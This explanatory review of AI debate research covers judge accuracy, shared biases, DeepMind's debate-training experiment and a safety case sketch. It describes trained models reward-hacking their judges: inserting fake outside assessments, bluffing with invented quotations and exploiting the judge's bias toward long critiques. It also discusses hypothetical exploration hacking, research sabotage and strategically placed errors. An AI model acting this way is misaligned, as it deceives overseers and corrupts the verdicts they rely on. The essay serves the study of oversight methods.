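The results for AI judges varied by model. Carro and colleagues tested the judges with and without a system prompt that gave them a true or false belief about the topic. The table shows accuracy before and after a debate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

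| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned true or false belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Debate reduced accuracy most for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from an already low 13.1% to 8.1%.

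The paper's title is too sweeping, since three of the five models in the table improved significantly in one condition or the other. Without an assigned belief, these models were far more accurate than people before and after the debate, probably because their training data included the facts. The assigned beliefs are a doubtful substitute for real ones. The prompt instructed models to answer from a given perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its assigned view may just have been following the prompt.

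Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why people gained, and it fits the 2024 hidden-article results. It also makes the finding less encouraging for DeepMind, which expects to use human judges when it aligns a model in practice. The study tested only whether debate can give people facts they don't know, which is easier than helping them follow reasoning that is beyond them.

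*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had AIs and elite competitive debaters each try to change people's minds about British policy in text conversations. The AIs shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed and length, about 50 words a message instead of nearly 300. The setup resembles consultancy, since there was no opposing AI, and the questions had no correct answer. The study therefore did not test whether a false argument would beat a true one when equally capable AIs make both.

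### Errors that all judges share

If judges make random mistakes, designers can compensate by adding more judges. When eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if the judges share a bias, they go wrong on the same questions, and extra votes don't correct the mistakes. Worse, a debater can learn which questions those are and steer the debate towards them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

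People share biases of this kind. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching the answers online, participants became more confident even in the wrong ones. In a preliminary experiment, people who could talk to a weaker model and read one argument for each side were right 73% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues stress that such simple set-ups provide little evidence about longer debates.

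In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner explained how a shared bias could defeat that protocol. If people rate negative-sounding claims as improbable, Alice can word her subclaims to exploit that bias. Bob might respond by predicting what the human will say instead of what is true, but human judgments may be inconsistent with each other, and the rules require Bob's probabilities to be consistent. Alice can then catch him either disagreeing with the human or contradicting himself. Irving agreed that this was "a big issue". He was particularly concerned about using these methods to supervise automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

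Irving had proposed a partial remedy the month before, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which. The protocol then lets Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, overrule the human. Before the debate he commits to a rule R that marks some questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question he may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. The only restriction is that he can't mark too many:

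Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

Alice can win only if her argument survives every change that Bob is allowed to make. If it does, it would also survive the human's real errors, wherever they are. A claim that rests on a single human answer will fail because Bob can mark that question, so an honest debater again needs something like a stable argument.

Choosing μ is difficult. It could be the questions people ordinarily face, but trained debaters might ask very strange ones, and nearly all of those could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. Or it could be the questions that actually come up in debates. Developers can observe those, but have no particular reason to think people answer them well. Irving raised this problem himself, and also noted that the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

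A commenter pointed out that the rule might give Bob too much power. With a million possible questions and ε = 1%, he can mark 10,000 of them, which could include every question relevant to the topic. Another asked how to measure ε without correct answers to compare with. Two suggestions in reply were to pay teams of experts to spend longer on a sample of questions, and to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The second would set the margin for human error near the largest value that still allows useful progress, but the true error rate might be higher.

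Using varied judges is another possible defence, since they may not all share the same bias. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model discuss a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but with a mixture of models it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the experiment does not show which kind of variety helped. Any bias common to all the models would also remain.

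### Criticism of the experiments

Barnes and Irving think experiments like these don't test debate hard enough. Irving finds them underpowered and wants new datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. A two-answer question that a debater can argue in 150 words leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden flaw.

Barnes wants well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and wants researchers to test whether the judge reached the correct answer "with very high reliability". Most studies instead test whether debate beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and therefore shallow. Irving agreed and said this high standard set Barnes's original experiments apart from some later ones.

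A high standard also makes a small number of deep debates informative. If a protocol led judges to the right answer 99% of the time, ten debates would produce two or more wrong verdicts only about 0.4% of the time, so that result in ten careful debates could be enough to reject the claim that the protocol meets the standard. Confirming that it does would take many more debates, about 300 in a row without an error.

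In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested a test closer to the research advice that people may want from AI. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who cannot see it, has to decide whether the proof uses some other named theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different valid proof, so checking the mathematics will not settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

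## The objection that debate training would not make a model safe

A debater trained to win can learn from thousands of scored attempts, so it may exploit weaknesses in the judge that a model merely prompted to argue would never look for. Even if the judge scores debates reliably, a model that earned its rewards honestly in training might behave differently once deployed. Researchers now have some evidence about how judges fare against trained debaters, but very little about how those debaters behave after training.

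### DeepMind's training experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which DeepMind published in August 2026, used mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both debaters, writing a solution as Alice and criticising it as Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

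The team knew the right answers but used them only for measurement, since nobody would have them on the tasks debate is meant for. In the single-player baseline, the judge saw Alice's solution with no criticism. The team also trained a model directly on the right answers, as a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the right answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers, though the gain was only about two percentage points. The team cared more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge gave Alice higher and higher scores while her answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.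 This is useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when a model's accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to write with more authority than her work justified, to claim that problems were flawed, and to insert remarks that looked like someone else's assessment of her work. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained such remarks. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice faced Bob, she still took shortcuts but did not develop these habits.

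The two-point gain comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Another possible confound is that debate put less pressure on the judge per training step than the baseline did, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. This could account for some of the delay in reward hacking, and a single-player run at the lower learning rate would show how much.

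### Weaker judges and misaligned prompts

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy were best when Alice could rebut Bob's critique, worse with a critique alone and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help. These results support the theory more than the experiments on untrained debaters, in which rebuttals rarely mattered, because they suggest that extra rounds help when the judge can hardly solve the problems alone.

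In the debates, Bob mostly bluffed by making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. The team called the improved verdicts a tentative positive sign but said it had hoped for better behaviour from both debaters.

In another test, Alice's prompt told her to give wrong answers. At first she did, though she sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After training she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice with the normal prompt.

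This is weaker evidence for debate than it may seem, because Alice also dropped the instruction when she had no critic. The test mainly shows that reinforcement learning overrides prompts, and it can override good ones too. Bob's default prompt told him that his primary duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob prompted to attack. When the team instead told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, training didn't correct him. He kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him, although Alice's accuracy still rose.

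Prompting a model to misbehave is also a mild form of misalignment, as the team pointed out. The model can drop an instruction as soon as it is rewarded for ignoring it. A model that had acquired a harmful goal in earlier training might give correct answers as long as it was being scored. The team left tests of learned misbehaviour to future work.

### Critics that fool the judge

In the team's first attempts, critiques could be any length. Bob's grew longer and longer, and because the judge was biased towards long critiques, Bob was soon winning almost every debate. The team concluded that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Limits of between 50 and 150 words prevented this here.

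A 150-word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, the kind for which a judge most needs help. A stronger critic might also be able to mislead the judge within 150 words. At the highest limit, Bob already became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate the game.

The team also tested whether Bob could do better if his reward depended on the truth. It froze Alice and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. When Bob only had to say whether Alice was correct, he learned to do this reasonably well. When he had to persuade the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved slowly. The model could evidently recognise many errors that it struggled to get the judge to accept. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade, but has not established which.

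The set-up may have made debate look worse than it is, because the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. If Bob finds a real mistake in the reasoning, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. A game about whether a particular step is valid would be easier to judge. But mathematics has definite answers, and the team expects that on more subjective tasks a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. The results may therefore not carry over to those tasks, which are the ones DeepMind most wants to use debate for.

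*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics and found that the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solutions became more accurate. Both can happen because training responds to differences in reward. If a correct solution wins 20% of the time and an incorrect one wins 5%, the model still earns more reward on average by being correct. DeepMind's team thinks its own results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve.

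Dishonest critics could matter even if users see only the solutions. In DeepMind's experiment, one model both wrote the solutions and criticized them, so the training that improved its solutions also taught it to bluff. The paper cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that learning to hack rewards can make a model misaligned more broadly. Whether bluffing as a critic has any such effect is an open question, and the team lists deception and scheming as subjects for future work.

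It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* selected the proposer's most convincing answers and the critic's most effective attacks, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. Across 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, selecting the attacks added no detectable benefit beyond that of having a critic, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small gain. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside Alice did no better than having no critic.

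A likely reason is that a model in training can carry a trick from one question to all the others, while the substitute method treats every question separately. When DeepMind's team trained models on a fifth of the problems, skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them, which suggests that such tricks spread easily. Alice may then also learn to exploit a critic that never changes.

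### What an accurate reward would leave unsolved

Even if researchers fixed all this and the judge's verdicts were almost always right, a developer would still have to show that a model trained on those verdicts is safe to use. UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch, which Irving co-authored, sets out what that would take. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman AI for research, and the danger is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

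The company runs two copies of the AI. One answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The other works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium of the game.
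2. Near that equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. The AI cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The second claim depends on reliable human judgements and on rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, which the two previous objections cover. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which is supposed to return no answer when a question has no stable argument. Returning no answer makes the AI less useful but not less safe.

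The first claim raises a new difficulty called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. Bob might know a decisive counterargument but never use it because he wants to keep it hidden. Since he never tries it, he is never rewarded for it, and training seems to be complete. The DeepMind experiment shows how hard this would be to detect. The team had debaters from different stages of training compete against each other and found that neither debater clearly improved after about 40% of the run. The debaters may have been near an equilibrium, but a model that was holding back could produce the same result.

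Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out that Alice held back during training. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back, but a Bob who shares her aims could hold back in the test too. They expect a solution to need new methods for examining the model's internals. They also consider whether a model is passing up reward a more precise question than whether it is scheming.

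The last two claims allow for a model that learned the wrong goal and only reveals it on unfamiliar tasks. The developer keeps running debates during deployment and retrains the model on the results. This works only if the stakes are low, meaning that a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let *c* be the most that one bad decision can cost and *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect. With a perfect reward, the total loss over *T* decisions grows no faster than

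*c* × *k* × √*T*.

If the AI makes 100 times as many decisions, this bound grows only tenfold, so the maximum average loss per decision falls to a tenth. But the bound is worthless if a single decision could be catastrophic, because *c* is then enormous.

A real debate would give an imperfect reward, and the guarantee would cover the average error rate, not any particular decision. An AI with a 0.1% error rate makes about ten mistakes in 10,000 decisions. A company could tolerate ten random mistakes, but an AI that wanted to do harm could save its ten for the decisions that mattered most. The fourth claim therefore has to hold even for the worst choice of mistakes, and it depends largely on the offline data centre, the resets and the monitoring.

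It is also hard to call research low-stakes. Resetting a data centre does not undo a false result that the company has already accepted, and if the result concerned the safety of the next model, the damage might appear much later. There is little evidence yet that debate would catch the false result. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza et al., 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at spotting sabotaged research, although the debaters were untrained.

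"An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" expresses doubt that anybody can make a strong case of this kind today, but hope that the techniques can be improved. It suggests combining the argument with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour, so that one flaw would not invalidate the whole case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. In the August 2026 debate with Irving that gustaf transcribed, Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving, who according to 80,000 Hours co-founded Resolution to work on that problem, signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, and better rules for debate would not answer it. The safety case requires a company to keep the data centre isolated, retrain the AI continually and refuse to use it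 for anything high-stakes, possibly while competitors do none of this.

### Could partial success do harm?

Some critics think a partly effective safety method could be worse than none. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about DeepMind's 2024 experiments with weak judges argued that debate research might increase the risk of catastrophe through risk compensation, the tendency to behave less cautiously when a danger seems smaller. Debate would fix only the failures that researchers understand, so the danger would seem to have fallen much further than it had. Companies might then deploy models too readily and trust AI-written safety research, and governments might not push for international coordination. The commenter was less worried about reckless developers, who would ignore warnings anyway, than about careful people who are slightly overconfident.

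Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that this argument proves too much, because engineers in other safety fields mostly ignored risk compensation (people taking more risks because they feel safer) and still made things safer. He gave seat belts as an example, though he said he had not looked into their history. Shah also thought the commenter had conflated risk compensation with an opportunity cost, in which having a weak safety measure reduces the will to adopt a stronger one. He thought this second effect was very small. If all work on building safer AI stopped, he said, companies would push ahead at much the same speed. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, and probably below 1%.

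The commenter agreed that safety work usually reduces risk in other fields but thought AI was different. Car makers understand their cars and learn from crashes, whereas developers can build an AI they don't understand, and one failure might be impossible to recover from. This is a fair objection to the analogy, because overconfidence about AI could last longer and do more harm. But the commenter offered no evidence of how much overconfidence debate research would create.

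Some invented numbers illustrate what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, debate would cut it to 19%, and a stronger measure, which has a 30% chance of being adopted, would cut it to 5% with or without debate. The overall risk without debate is 15.5%. If debate research lowers the chance of the stronger measure from 30% to less than 25%, it does more harm than good. But if the stronger measure had only a 5% chance to begin with, debate is worth having even if it eliminates that chance, since the overall risk falls from 19.25% to 19%. Debate is also worth having when the stronger measure has a 30% chance, even if it eliminates that chance, provided debate cuts the risk from 20% to 15% instead of 19%.

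The commenter's argument requires both that debate achieves little and that something much better is within reach. The commenter did not find Shah's figures for a ban foolish, which weakens the second claim, although measures short of a ban may be more likely. Shah eventually identified the central disagreement as whether technical work can do much to prevent catastrophe without extensive international coordination. The commenter mostly thought it could not in the time available, but said debate would be worth pursuing if there were 25 years to get things right.

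The commenter also asked, more modestly, for researchers to spend less effort raising benchmark scores and more finding out how debate fails. In practice the two are hard to separate. While trying to make debate training work, DeepMind's team learned that critics exploit the judge by default.
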